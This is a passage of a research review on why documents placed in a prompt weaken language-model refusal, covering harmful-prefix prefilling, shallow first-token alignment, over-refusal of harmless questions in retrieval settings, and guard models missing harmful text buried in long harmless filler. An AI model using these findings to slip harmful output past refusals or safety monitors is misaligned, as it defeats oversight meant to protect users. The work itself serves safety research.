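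The list in the on-topic response did not contain the specific facts in the expected answer, which may be typical of Qwen-2.5's additional harmful responses. Qwen-2.5's accuracy was only 1.4 points (about five questions) higher with on-topic documents than without documents. The model could have refused much less often without giving many more correct answers, so accuracy would understate the drop in refusals.

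### How inability answers hide a loss of refusal

Indira Saravanan and Fraser reasoned that if length alone made models unsafe, random documents should lead to as many harmful responses as on-topic ones. They found instead that random documents led to the fewest, and inferred that long context alone is not enough to make a model unsafe. They note that inability answers partly explain this result. The inference is sound if "unsafe" means producing harmful text under this instruction, but length may still make models refuse less.

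Let $\rho$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $\alpha$ the share of the remaining requests that get an inability answer, and $h$ the share of the rest that get a response judged harmful. The unsafe response rate is then

$$U = (1-\rho)(1-\alpha)h.$$

Suppose a model without documents refuses 80% of requests and gives no inability answers, and half of its other responses are harmful. Its unsafe response rate is 10%. Now suppose that on-topic documents halve the refusal rate to 40%, but two-thirds of the remaining requests get inability answers. If half of the other responses are still harmful, the unsafe response rate is $0.6 \times 0.333 \times 0.5$, which is again 10%. With random documents, if the refusal rate stays at 40% but the share of remaining requests that get inability answers, $\alpha$, rises to 95%, the unsafe response rate falls to 1.5%. These numbers are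 invented, but they show that the unsafe response rate can match the no-document baseline or fall below it even when the model refuses far less often.

The accuracy figures suggest that inability answers had a large effect. Without documents, Gemma-3 correctly answered about 89 of the harmful questions, so it knew those answers and was willing to give them. With random documents, it correctly answered about 7. The documents-only instruction explains this fall more simply than increased refusal would, because random articles about subjects such as birds and rivers give a model little reason to become more cautious.

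Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to sort the responses in which a tested model declined, and found that inability answers generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. When human annotators disagreed with the sorting, it was almost always because they thought the response was not a refusal. Typically the tested model had apologised for lacking the documents and then answered from general knowledge. The count of inability answers therefore includes some responses in which the model, like Qwen-2.5, went on to answer.

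Two reasons for declining may also apply at once. In one response, Gemma-3 wrote that the documents contained nothing relevant and that discussing the subject would be unethical. If a response gives only the first reason, we can't tell whether the model would have refused had the documents been useful. In a related test, Li, Wang and colleagues (*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, 2026) gave models harmless questions with planted documents designed to provoke refusal. When they removed the instruction to reply "I don't know", 206 of 212 such replies became explicit refusals.

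Another weakness of the comparison as a test of length is that the random documents were not always as long as the on-topic ones. In the example entry that Indira Saravanan and Fraser publish, the three on-topic articles total 33,864 characters and the three random ones 8,261, because one of the random articles is only 32 characters long. If such gaps are common, the random prompts were often fairly short. Even the longest possible random prompt, at 36,000 characters or about 9,000 tokens, would be short compared with the prompts of tens of thousands of tokens that other researchers have tested.

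A better test of the effect of length would match the number of characters and let the models use their own knowledge. The instructions would then give them no reason to decline, so any fall in refusals with random text would be visible. The observed pattern fits the task-framing explanation, which predicts that models will say they cannot answer when the documents are unrelated and will answer more often when the documents are on topic. It does not rule out dilution, because random text could weaken the refusal signal without leading to any harmful output.

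### Which responses the judges disagree about

The three guard models disagree most on certain subjects. The table shows the share of responses each one flagged in five of the 20 categories, across all models and conditions.

| Category | LlamaGuard-3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
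| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| All 20 categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

The overall rates are fairly close, partly because large differences cancel out. ShieldGemma flagged twice as many responses about chemical weapons as LlamaGuard-3 did, but almost none about fraud. This is probably because the researchers ran ShieldGemma with four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud does not fit neatly into any of them. On fraud questions, the majority rule therefore in effect requires LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard to agree.

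This matters less for comparisons between conditions, because each condition has the same questions. Those comparisons could still be wrong if documents change the style of a response and the judges react to style. An answer drawn from an encyclopaedia may read as history, and the unflagged historical descriptions suggest that judges are sometimes lenient with such text. Leniency could hardly reverse the large rise in harm when the documents contain the answer, but smaller differences, such as Phi-4's slight rise with on-topic documents, are less certain.

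Accuracy agreed best with WildGuard (kappa 0.67), but this does not show which guard model is right, because an accurate response may be harmless and a dangerous one may lack the expected answer. Agreement among all four measures was moderate (kappa 0.56).

### Reconciling the two experiments with Llama

An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's unsafe response rate rose from 0.3% to 7.9% with safe documents in the prompt. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no such rise in Llama-3.1-8B with on-topic documents. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a rise of 7.6 points would mean about 26 more harmful responses to 346 questions, which would be hard to miss.

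An instruction to use only the documents can't explain the difference by itself, because both teams gave one. Length doesn't easily explain it either. If length were the main cause, the later study should have found the larger effect, because its on-topic articles could total 36,000 characters, compared with about 5,000 or more for An and colleagues' five paragraphs.

Changing the judges probably didn't hide a rise either. An and colleagues used only Llama Guard 2, while the later study used a majority vote of three judges. But in the later study LlamaGuard-3 flagged fewer responses than the majority did, so a Llama Guard model is not obviously stricter than the majority. The two versions of Llama were trained differently, and Llama-3.1 may lose less of its tendency to refuse when documents are present, but neither team tested both versions.

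The difference in questions could matter more. An and colleagues' collection includes requests to write something harmful, such as a misleading speech, which a model can do using harmless facts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests for harmful content and for specialised advice, and asked for particular facts and methods found in Wikipedia. If the documents lack the fact and the model has been told to use only the documents, it is natural for the model to say it can't answer, but much less so when the request is for a speech.

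The two teams also meant different things by a safe document. An and colleagues checked whether a paragraph was harmful, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked whether an article answered the question. An encyclopaedia article about a historical weapon could count as harmless and still answer the question. Some of An and colleagues' safe paragraphs may therefore have supplied part of the answer, which would bring their rate closer to the later study's result for documents that contain the answer. This can't account for the whole rise, because An and colleagues often found harmful information in the responses that was in none of the paragraphs.

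The most plausible reading is that on-topic documents weaken refusal in some models, and that the type of request determines whether the model then gives a harmful response or says it cannot answer. A direct test would give both versions of Llama both sets of questions, using documents checked for harmful content and for whether they contain the answer.

### When documents increase refusal

Documents can also make a model refuse more. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) studies harmless questions that models decline when some of the retrieved passages are harmful. Its dataset, RAGRefuse, combines harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages in different arrangements. The test set has 495 prompts, 263 of which contain a harmless question.

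Llama-3.1-8B declined 53.4% of the harmless questions. Adding only harmless passages had little effect, but placing a harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the refusal rate, and the rate rose further as more harmful passages were added. The model declined chemistry questions most often and cybersecurity questions among the least often. Qwen1.5-7B declined only 4.7%. Maskey and colleagues attribute this to its being a reasoning model, but it is an ordinary chat model, so the difference more likely comes from how the two developers trained their models.

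Part of this rise may also consist of inability answers, in which a model says the question can't be answered. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and the scoring counted these indirect refusals together with direct ones. Replacing harmless passages with harmful ones may leave less text that answers the harmless question. If that produced more inability answers, the study would overstate refusal.

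Maskey and colleagues also reduced these refusals without retraining. They built a counterpart to the refusal direction by comparing harmless questions that a model answered with harmless questions that it declined. They then added this direction to the residual stream as the model wrote each token, to push it towards answering. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of these refusals fell from 53.4% to 4.3%, but this doesn't show which kind of declining the change removed. Fixing refusal loss would require pushing the model the other way, towards refusing, on harmful questions.

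If a substantial share of the declined questions were true refusals, the strong form of task framing is wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, because refusals rose with the harmful text while the instruction to answer from passages stayed the same. The dilution explanation would also need to be extended, because added text can strengthen the signal for refusal as well as draw attention away from the request. This may be one reason Llama-3.1-8B withheld so many answers in the Ottawa test when the answer was present, since the article that supplied the answer also added harmful text to the prompt.

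## Refusal concentrated in the first tokens of the response

Documents can change how a model handles a harmful request, but the change becomes visible only when the model begins to write. In most refusals, the first few words determine the outcome. The best-known version of this observation comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared two chat models with the same models before safety training in 2024 and found that the versions differed mainly in how they began a response. This explains well why a model that has started to answer a harmful question seldom stops, but it doesn't explain why adding documents would make the model start answering.

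### How much safety training changes each token

Qi and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. Take a harmful instruction $x$ and a harmful answer $y$. At position $k$, the chat model (the aligned model) and its version from before safety training (the base model) both receive the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. Each then assigns a probability to every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence at that position is

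$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

$D_k$ is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to all tokens. If the aligned model gives the token "I" a probability of 95%, the base model gives it 5%, and the other tokens have the same relative probabilities in both models, $D_k$ is about 2.65.

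The instructions were the 330 in the HEx-PHI test set, and the harmful answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the aligned model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, where the two models' predictions were similar.

Part of the early difference may come from instruction training rather than safety training. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has also learned to respond to instructions in a certain style, which affects how its responses begin. Comparing both with a chat model that had no safety training would separate the two effects.

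In a second, more direct experiment, Qi and colleagues made base models begin their responses with a refusal phrase and let them continue. Without the phrase, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 14.4% when the response began with "I apologize" and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma-7B base model, the rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, and a base model learns this pattern before any safety training. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making the refusal phrase more likely.

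The reverse also holds: if a response has already begun as a harmful answer, most models carry on with it.

### Why training changes the later tokens so little

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern partly to the training data. People who write example responses have no reason to write one that starts with harmful instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a response that starts with harmful content, so training rarely has such a response to correct.

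But this doesn't explain why a full refusal of several hundred tokens should teach the model mostly about its first few. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation based on how predictable the later tokens are. They call the tendency of a language model to continue in the way a response has begun autoregressive consistency. In its ideal form, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of every next token in the training response:

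$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the model in proportion to how much each token's loss depends on the model's parameters. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct next token and $z$ the raw score that the model converts into that probability. The derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

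If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 0.02, the training signal on that word's score is 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot fulfill your", the signal is 0.02. By this measure, the model learns about fifty times as much from the opening word.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. After position $t_c$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the scores. They also show that these later probabilities stay close to the base model's through a series of small training steps, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The theorem caps the step size according to the number of steps, so it covers only a limited amount of training.

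Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. With 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, they recorded the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, but 0.5 is far from certainty. The proof gives an upper bound of $2\varepsilon$ on a quantity that can never exceed 1/4, so the bound is informative only for tokens with a probability above 87.5%. An average near 0.5 could include many such tokens, but the theorem doesn't cover the rest. For a token at 0.5, the training signal is still about half its maximum. Predictability therefore probably explains some of the concentration, but it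 is hard to say how much.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration to position itself. On this view, early tokens receive stronger training signals because they depend on less preceding text and affect every later prediction. Under the predictability account, the model should learn a lot from an unexpected token late in a response, but under this one it should learn much less.

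### Training models to recover from a bad start

One of Qi and colleagues' two remedies bears on that disagreement, because it places unexpected tokens late in a response. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a response starts with part of a harmful answer $h$ and then switches to a refusal $r$. The training objective was

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

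with $\alpha = 0.2$. In half of the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own earlier responses $y'$, to keep its general behaviour the same.

After this training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions. The model also became much better at recovering after starting a harmful answer. When the response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on everyday instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The large effect of just 256 examples fits the predictability account well, since a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is highly unexpected, though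 position may still contribute.

The other remedy protects the opening tokens when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss with

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the model is tied to its earlier behaviour at position $t$. The training signal for a token shrinks as its probability rises above the original value. When the probability has grown by a factor of about 2.7, the signal is down to 24% of its normal strength for $\beta_t = 2$, but still 95% for $\beta_t = 0.1$. They used 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the rest.

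Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a harmless dataset of conversations with summaries, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint, the rate was 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good (50.1 against 51.7 on a standard overlap score). In Gemma-1.1-7B, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data barely changed the rate. Developers who adapt a model to summarise documents might therefore weaken refusal before any document reaches the prompt. But the constraint only limits changes to the model's weights, so it cannot undo the refusal loss caused by adding documents to a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

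These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than most, but refused less than 25% of the time once a response contained 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Recovery training of the kind that Qi and colleagues proposed greatly improved refusal but did not make it reliable. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2-9B model with this training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the original model.

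Zhang and colleagues restored refusal without retraining. At intervals during a response, they inserted the template markers that normally open the model's turn and checked whether the model would refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 did so over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In the open models, a simple classifier applied to the internal vectors at the inserted markers separated harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy. The information needed for refusal was evidently still available halfway through a harmful answer, although the model did not normally act on it. This fits the evidence from Zhao and colleagues on the same markers.

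In another approach, described in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from randomly chosen layers and token positions while training the model to refuse, so that it would learn to rebuild refusal at any point. They report that this cut the success rate of several attacks by about 95%. If documents weaken refusal by suppressing the same direction, this training might help with documents too, but that is a guess because the tests used adversarial prompts, not harmless documents.

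### The first generated token in reasoning models

Reasoning models, however, write out a chain of reasoning before the final response and seldom open with a refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by training Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model.

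They tracked refusal inside the models with a relative of the refusal direction. For each layer $l$ they found a vector $v_l$ by switching off the attention heads that contribute most to refusal in the chat model and recording what changed. The refusal strength at token position $t$ is then the average over all $L$ layers of how far the internal vector $h_{l,t}$ points along $v_l$:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l.$$

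While the models processed a harmful prompt, the reasoning models' refusal strength partly matched that of the chat models. It dropped sharply at the first generated token, while the chat models' remained high. Yang and colleagues report how much this gap widened as a percentage of the average size of the values involved: 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (R1-8B), 100% for the 14-billion Qwen model and 20% for the 7-billion Qwen model (R1-7B).

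They then intervened at that token and counted unsafe responses on a set of harmful questions called StrongReject, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge.

| Intervention | R1-8B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| Response begins with "Safety" | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| Response begins with an eight-token phrase about safety | 10.5% | 24.6% |
| Refusal vectors added at the first token only | 7.4% | 15.0% |
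| Learned token at the end of the prompt | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Learned token at the start of the prompt | 41.9% | 64.9% |

The learned token is artificial. Yang and colleagues optimised its vector on 1,000 examples and left the rest of the model unchanged. The token worked only when it came directly before the response. It also raised the share of harmless questions the models declined, from 5.2% to 11.6% for R1-8B and from 13.2% to 37.2% for R1-7B.

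The interventions are good evidence that the model's state at the start of the response affects whether it refuses, but weaker evidence that the measured drop makes these models unsafe. R1-7B had by far the smallest drop but a higher unsafe response rate than R1-8B. R1-8B's refusal strength fell at the first token on harmless prompts too, so some of the drop may reflect the change from reading to reasoning. Every opening in the prefix test mentioned safety, so the words themselves may have turned the reasoning towards safety. Adding the refusal vectors avoids this problem because it introduces no words.

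Reasoning models are also a counterexample to the strong form of the first-token explanation. Most of their responses opened with "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. A model can therefore begin without refusing and still refuse later, at least if it reasons before it answers.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the agreeable opening. In the reasoning models, the most influential instruction or formatting word contributed 3.3 to 3.5 times as much as the most influential harmful word, compared with about 1.9 to 2.2 times in the chat models. This gives some support to task framing, because words that set a task seem to push the model into starting it. But the ratio in the reasoning models was nearly the same for requests they eventually refused (3.3) as for those they answered harmfully (3.5), so it is of little use for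 predicting which requests get a harmful response.

### Responses that open by referring to the documents

A response based on documents can naturally open with a phrase such as "According to the documents", which could lead to a harmful answer, a statement that the model is unable to answer, or a refusal. Safety training on requests without documents contains few, if any, refusals after such an opening, so what comes next depends mostly on patterns the model learned from ordinary text, where a phrase that introduces a source is usually followed by what the source contains. An opening that admits a lack of information also offers little protection. The Qwen-2.5 response reported by Indira Saravanan and Fraser began with such a disclaimer and went on to give harmful advice. An instruction to reply with a single letter leaves even less room for refusal, because the first token is already the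 answer.

A simple formula shows how much the opening can matter. Let $h_t$ be the chance that the model starts a refusal at token $t$, given that it has not started one before. The chance that a response of $T$ tokens never turns into a refusal is

$$P(\text{no refusal}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-h_t).$$

The values in the next table are invented for illustration. Each response has 100 tokens, and the chance of starting a refusal is the same at every token after the first.

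| Case | $h_1$ | Each later $h_t$ | Chance of never refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0.98 | 0.001 | 1.8% |
| With documents | 0.90 | 0.001 | 9.1% |
| With documents, later chances doubled | 0.90 | 0.002 | 8.2% |
| Bare request, model that recovers well | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| With documents, model that recovers well | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.06% |

When $h_1$ falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the chance of never refusing rises fivefold. Doubling all the later chances of refusing hardly makes up for this, because they are so close to zero. In a model that recovers well, the same fall also makes the chance of never refusing five times higher, but it stays below 0.1%. A fall of this size is not extreme, since the results of An and colleagues imply that Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell by at least nine percentage points when Wikipedia paragraphs were in the prompt.

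The formula assumes that the model samples each token according to its probability. If it always picks the most likely token, a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 changes nothing, because a refusal is still the most likely opening. Documents would then matter only for requests where they make another opening more likely than the refusal. Documents may also lower the values of $h_t$ after the opening.

A model might also recover more easily after a harmless opening than in the tests by Qi and colleagues, where the response already contained part of a harmful answer. Their 256 training examples contained only harmful openings to requests without documents, so it is unknown whether the benefit carries over to prompts with documents. A sensible extension would add responses that begin by citing a document and then refuse.

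### A decision that precedes the first token

The first-token explanation also has to explain why $h_1$ falls. In ordinary chat models, the cause probably lies in how the model processes the prompt. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. They tested it on seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using prompts without added documents. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier gave the refused prompt the higher refusal score more than 99% of the time. The opening words therefore mostly reflect an outcome that was largely settled before the model wrote anything.

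The same study shows that refusal doesn't depend on one particular phrase, but does depend heavily on whether the response starts to comply. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals on a set of 100 harmful requests, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". Howard and colleagues then raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. Of the new responses to requests the model had refused, 43% departed from the original opening within four tokens, and about half of those (roughly 21% of all the new responses) no longer matched any phrase on a list of known refusal phrases. Yet at most 6.6% of the new responses stopped being refusals, so many evidently declined in other words. The model rarely started to comply and then refused. Among the refusals that the phrase list missed in normal use, only 4.3% had begun as if the model were complying.

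No published study appears to have measured how likely a model is to open with a refusal when given the same harmful requests with and without documents. The existing figures are for requests without added text. In *SDialog* (2025), which describes a software toolkit, Llama-3-8B gave the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first word was "Here", at 0.26. Studies that add text usually judge whole responses, as Maskey and colleagues did with retrieved passages and *When Refusals Fail* (2025) did with agents whose prompts contained up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The closest result seems to be in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), where the refusal signal at the last input token of Qwen3-14B weakened as the reasoning text before it grew longer.

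The missing measurement would have to follow each likely opening far enough to see which reason the model gives, because the probability of an opening is an imperfect measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of the opening "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. This opening accounted for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 prompts, but its probability separated refusals from other responses only moderately well, with a score of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding documents would make it even less reliable, because a response can also begin with "I can't" when the model says it is unable to answer.

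A classifier reading at the last token of the prompt would also help, provided the classifier works on long prompts as well as short ones. If the reading stayed strong while refusal openings became less likely, the loss would arise at the start of the response, much as in the reasoning models. If the reading weakened too, the cause would be how the model processes the documents, the instruction or the request, and the first-token explanation would explain only why the model fails to recover afterwards.

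## Attention spread over more text

Added documents could compete with the request for the model's attention, weakening a refusal before the response begins. This dilution explanation is the easiest of the four to quantify. The best measurements come from guard models, which miss far more harmful text when harmless text surrounds it. It is much less certain that the same happens when a chat model decides whether to refuse a direct question.

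### How the request's share depends on length

An attention head first gives every token a score $s_j$, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose that the $m$ tokens of the request all have the score $s+d$ and the $n$ other tokens all have the score $s$. The factor $e^s$ cancels, and the request's attention share is

$$A = \frac{m\,e^{s+d}}{m\,e^{s+d} + n\,e^{s}} = \frac{m\,e^{d}}{m\,e^{d} + n}.$$

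The score advantage $d$ measures how strongly the head favours the request. Each extra unit multiplies the weight of a request token, relative to a document token, by about 2.7. The head in the earlier illustration, which favoured the request 150 to 1, has a $d$ of about 5. For a request of 20 tokens, the formula gives these shares:

| Other tokens | $d = 0$ | $d = 3$ | $d = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
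| 1,000 | 2.0% | 29% | 89% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 9% | 67% |
| 32,000 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 20% |

For a request of fixed length, the share depends only on the ratio of $e^d$ to $n$. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 other tokens multiplies $n$ by 32, so the share stays the same only if $e^d$ also grows 32-fold. That requires $d$ to rise by $\ln 32$, or about 3.5, whatever its starting value. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derive the same logarithmic requirement.

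No ordinary transformer can keep a head's attention concentrated on a few tokens as the text grows indefinitely. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that when a model has a finite vocabulary, the scores in each head stay within fixed limits. If $\delta$ is the largest gap between scores that those limits allow, no token's weight in a text of $n$ tokens can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

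The proof leaves open whether dilution matters at the lengths people use. When Veličković and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across the heads of the smaller model and 5.8 across those of the larger. Since $d$ cannot exceed $\delta$, a head with a $\delta$ of 5.7 could give a 20-token request at most 86% of its attention against 1,000 other tokens, and at most 16% against 32,000. But the largest $\delta$ in the smaller model was 14.8, enough to keep over 99% on the request even against 32,000 tokens. A few heads could therefore avoid dilution at any realistic length, and experiments would have to show whether they include the heads that matter for refusal.

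The formula also treats all document tokens alike. But a head that responds to mentions of explosives may score an encyclopaedia article about explosives as highly as the request, so on-topic text could draw more attention away from the request than unrelated text of the same length.

### Guard models with harmful text in harmless filler

Chen and colleagues measured the effect in 13 guard models, two of which they ran in both a strict and a loose setting. They took short prompts and responses labeled safe or unsafe from 17 public test sets and surrounded each with harmless filler. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 43,000 tokens).

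The filler came from English Wikipedia. A group of guard models screened every passage, both as a prompt and as a response, and the team dropped any passage that at least one model flagged. The team placed the labelled item at the start, the end or one of three points in between. Half of the texts used random filler, and the other half used the filler most similar to the item.

The table shows recall (the share of unsafe items that a model labelled unsafe) by total length in words. The averages use the strict setting for the two models that have one.

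| Guard model | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Average of thirteen (computed) | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 32.6% | 25.1% |

Recall of safe items rose by an average of only 1.3 percentage points over the fifteen settings, but this offers limited reassurance, because in eleven of them it rose as the models labelled more items of both kinds safe. At the greatest length, ShieldGemma labelled every item safe, so its recall of safe items was 100%. In two other models, recall of safe items fell by 27 and 32 points, mostly because more than a third of their outputs at the greatest length were unreadable and counted as errors. WildGuard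 was one of these two models, so its collapse was partly a failure to produce valid labels.

The result also holds without Wikipedia text. When the filler was conversations, computer code or Chinese text, six of the models lost between 33 and 41 points of recall on unsafe items.

### Separating proportion from length

Adding harmless text makes the harmful item a smaller share of the input, but it also makes the input longer, and some models handle long inputs badly whatever they contain. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled whole texts with copies of the harmful item. In the formula, $m$ then grows with the text while $n$ stays at the few tokens of the template, so the harmful content is not diluted.

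Recall still fell by 17.9 points, from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, compared with 50.9 points when the text grew through harmless filler. If the two effects add up, length accounts for about a third of the 50.9-point loss and dilution for the rest.

The split probably overstates dilution's share of the loss. When a long text contains hundreds of copies of a harmful request, the model has hundreds of chances to detect it, which may offset some of the damage that length does. It has only one chance when the text contains a single harmful item. The control is therefore good evidence that proportion matters a great deal, but weaker evidence of how much of the loss length causes by itself.

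Recall also depends on the item's position. In prompts of 16,384 words, it was 30.9 points higher for items at either end than for items further inside. A typical RAG prompt has the question at the end, so figures averaged over all positions overstate its danger. But the advantage doesn't last as prompts get longer. Recall for items at the end fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768.

### What changed inside the guard models

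In six of the guard models, Chen and colleagues recorded attention from the last token of the input, where the model computes its label. Averaged over all heads and layers, attention to the harmful item fell only by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest input to the longest, although the text became 128 times longer. For a 100-word item, the formula gives a fourfold fall if $d$ is about 4.7. However, the same average could also result if some heads gave no attention to the filler and others gave almost none to the item.

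As attention fell, the models' preference for the label "unsafe" over "safe" also weakened. In the texts made of copies, neither fell systematically. Across the 48 combinations of model and length, attention still correlated with the preference for "unsafe" (0.65) after the effect of length was statistically removed, and that preference still correlated with recall (0.83). The 48 combinations come from only six models, so these correlations are less reliable than they look.

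When the researchers let the models see only the harmful item and the template, recall across the three longest text lengths rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead showed an equal amount of filler without the item, the models called 24.0% of the texts unsafe, so the improvement did not come from shortening the text. The 24.0% rate also suggests that the models would have flagged a good part of the original 47.8% even without the harmful item.

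A more targeted intervention increased attention to the harmful item in the 5% of heads that favoured it most consistently. Multiplying the attention weights by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads therefore affects the label, but an eightfold increase raised recall only about a quarter as much as removing the filler did. The rest of the filler's effect may depend on other heads, on earlier tokens that also attend to the item, or on some other way the filler influences the model.

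### Two repairs without retraining

The first fix Chen and colleagues propose is to make $n$ small again by cutting a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words. The guard model labels each piece separately, and the whole text counts as unsafe if any piece does.

The second intervention sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing their scores by a number $\tau$ below one, so $d$ in the formula becomes $d/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, an advantage of 3 becomes 6, and the request's share of attention against 32,000 tokens rises from 1.2% to 20%. Unlike the intervention above, this doesn't require marking the harmful text in advance, but it helps only if that text already has the higher scores.

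The team chose the settings for each length on one part of the data and tested them on another. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines recall of unsafe items with the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

| Measure (average of six guard models) | No repair | Separate pieces | Sharper attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on held-out items, all lengths | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Recall of safe items | 83.1% | 70.6% | 78.1% |
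| Processing at 32,768 words, relative to one normal run | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Over five test sets, including long model responses and long adversarial prompts, checking the text in separate pieces raised F1 or recall by an average of 21.8 points, and sharpening attention raised it by 12.6 points. But checking pieces separately causes more false alarms, because each piece is another chance to flag something harmless. When safe texts of 32,768 words were split into 64-word pieces, the models wrongly flagged 75% of them.

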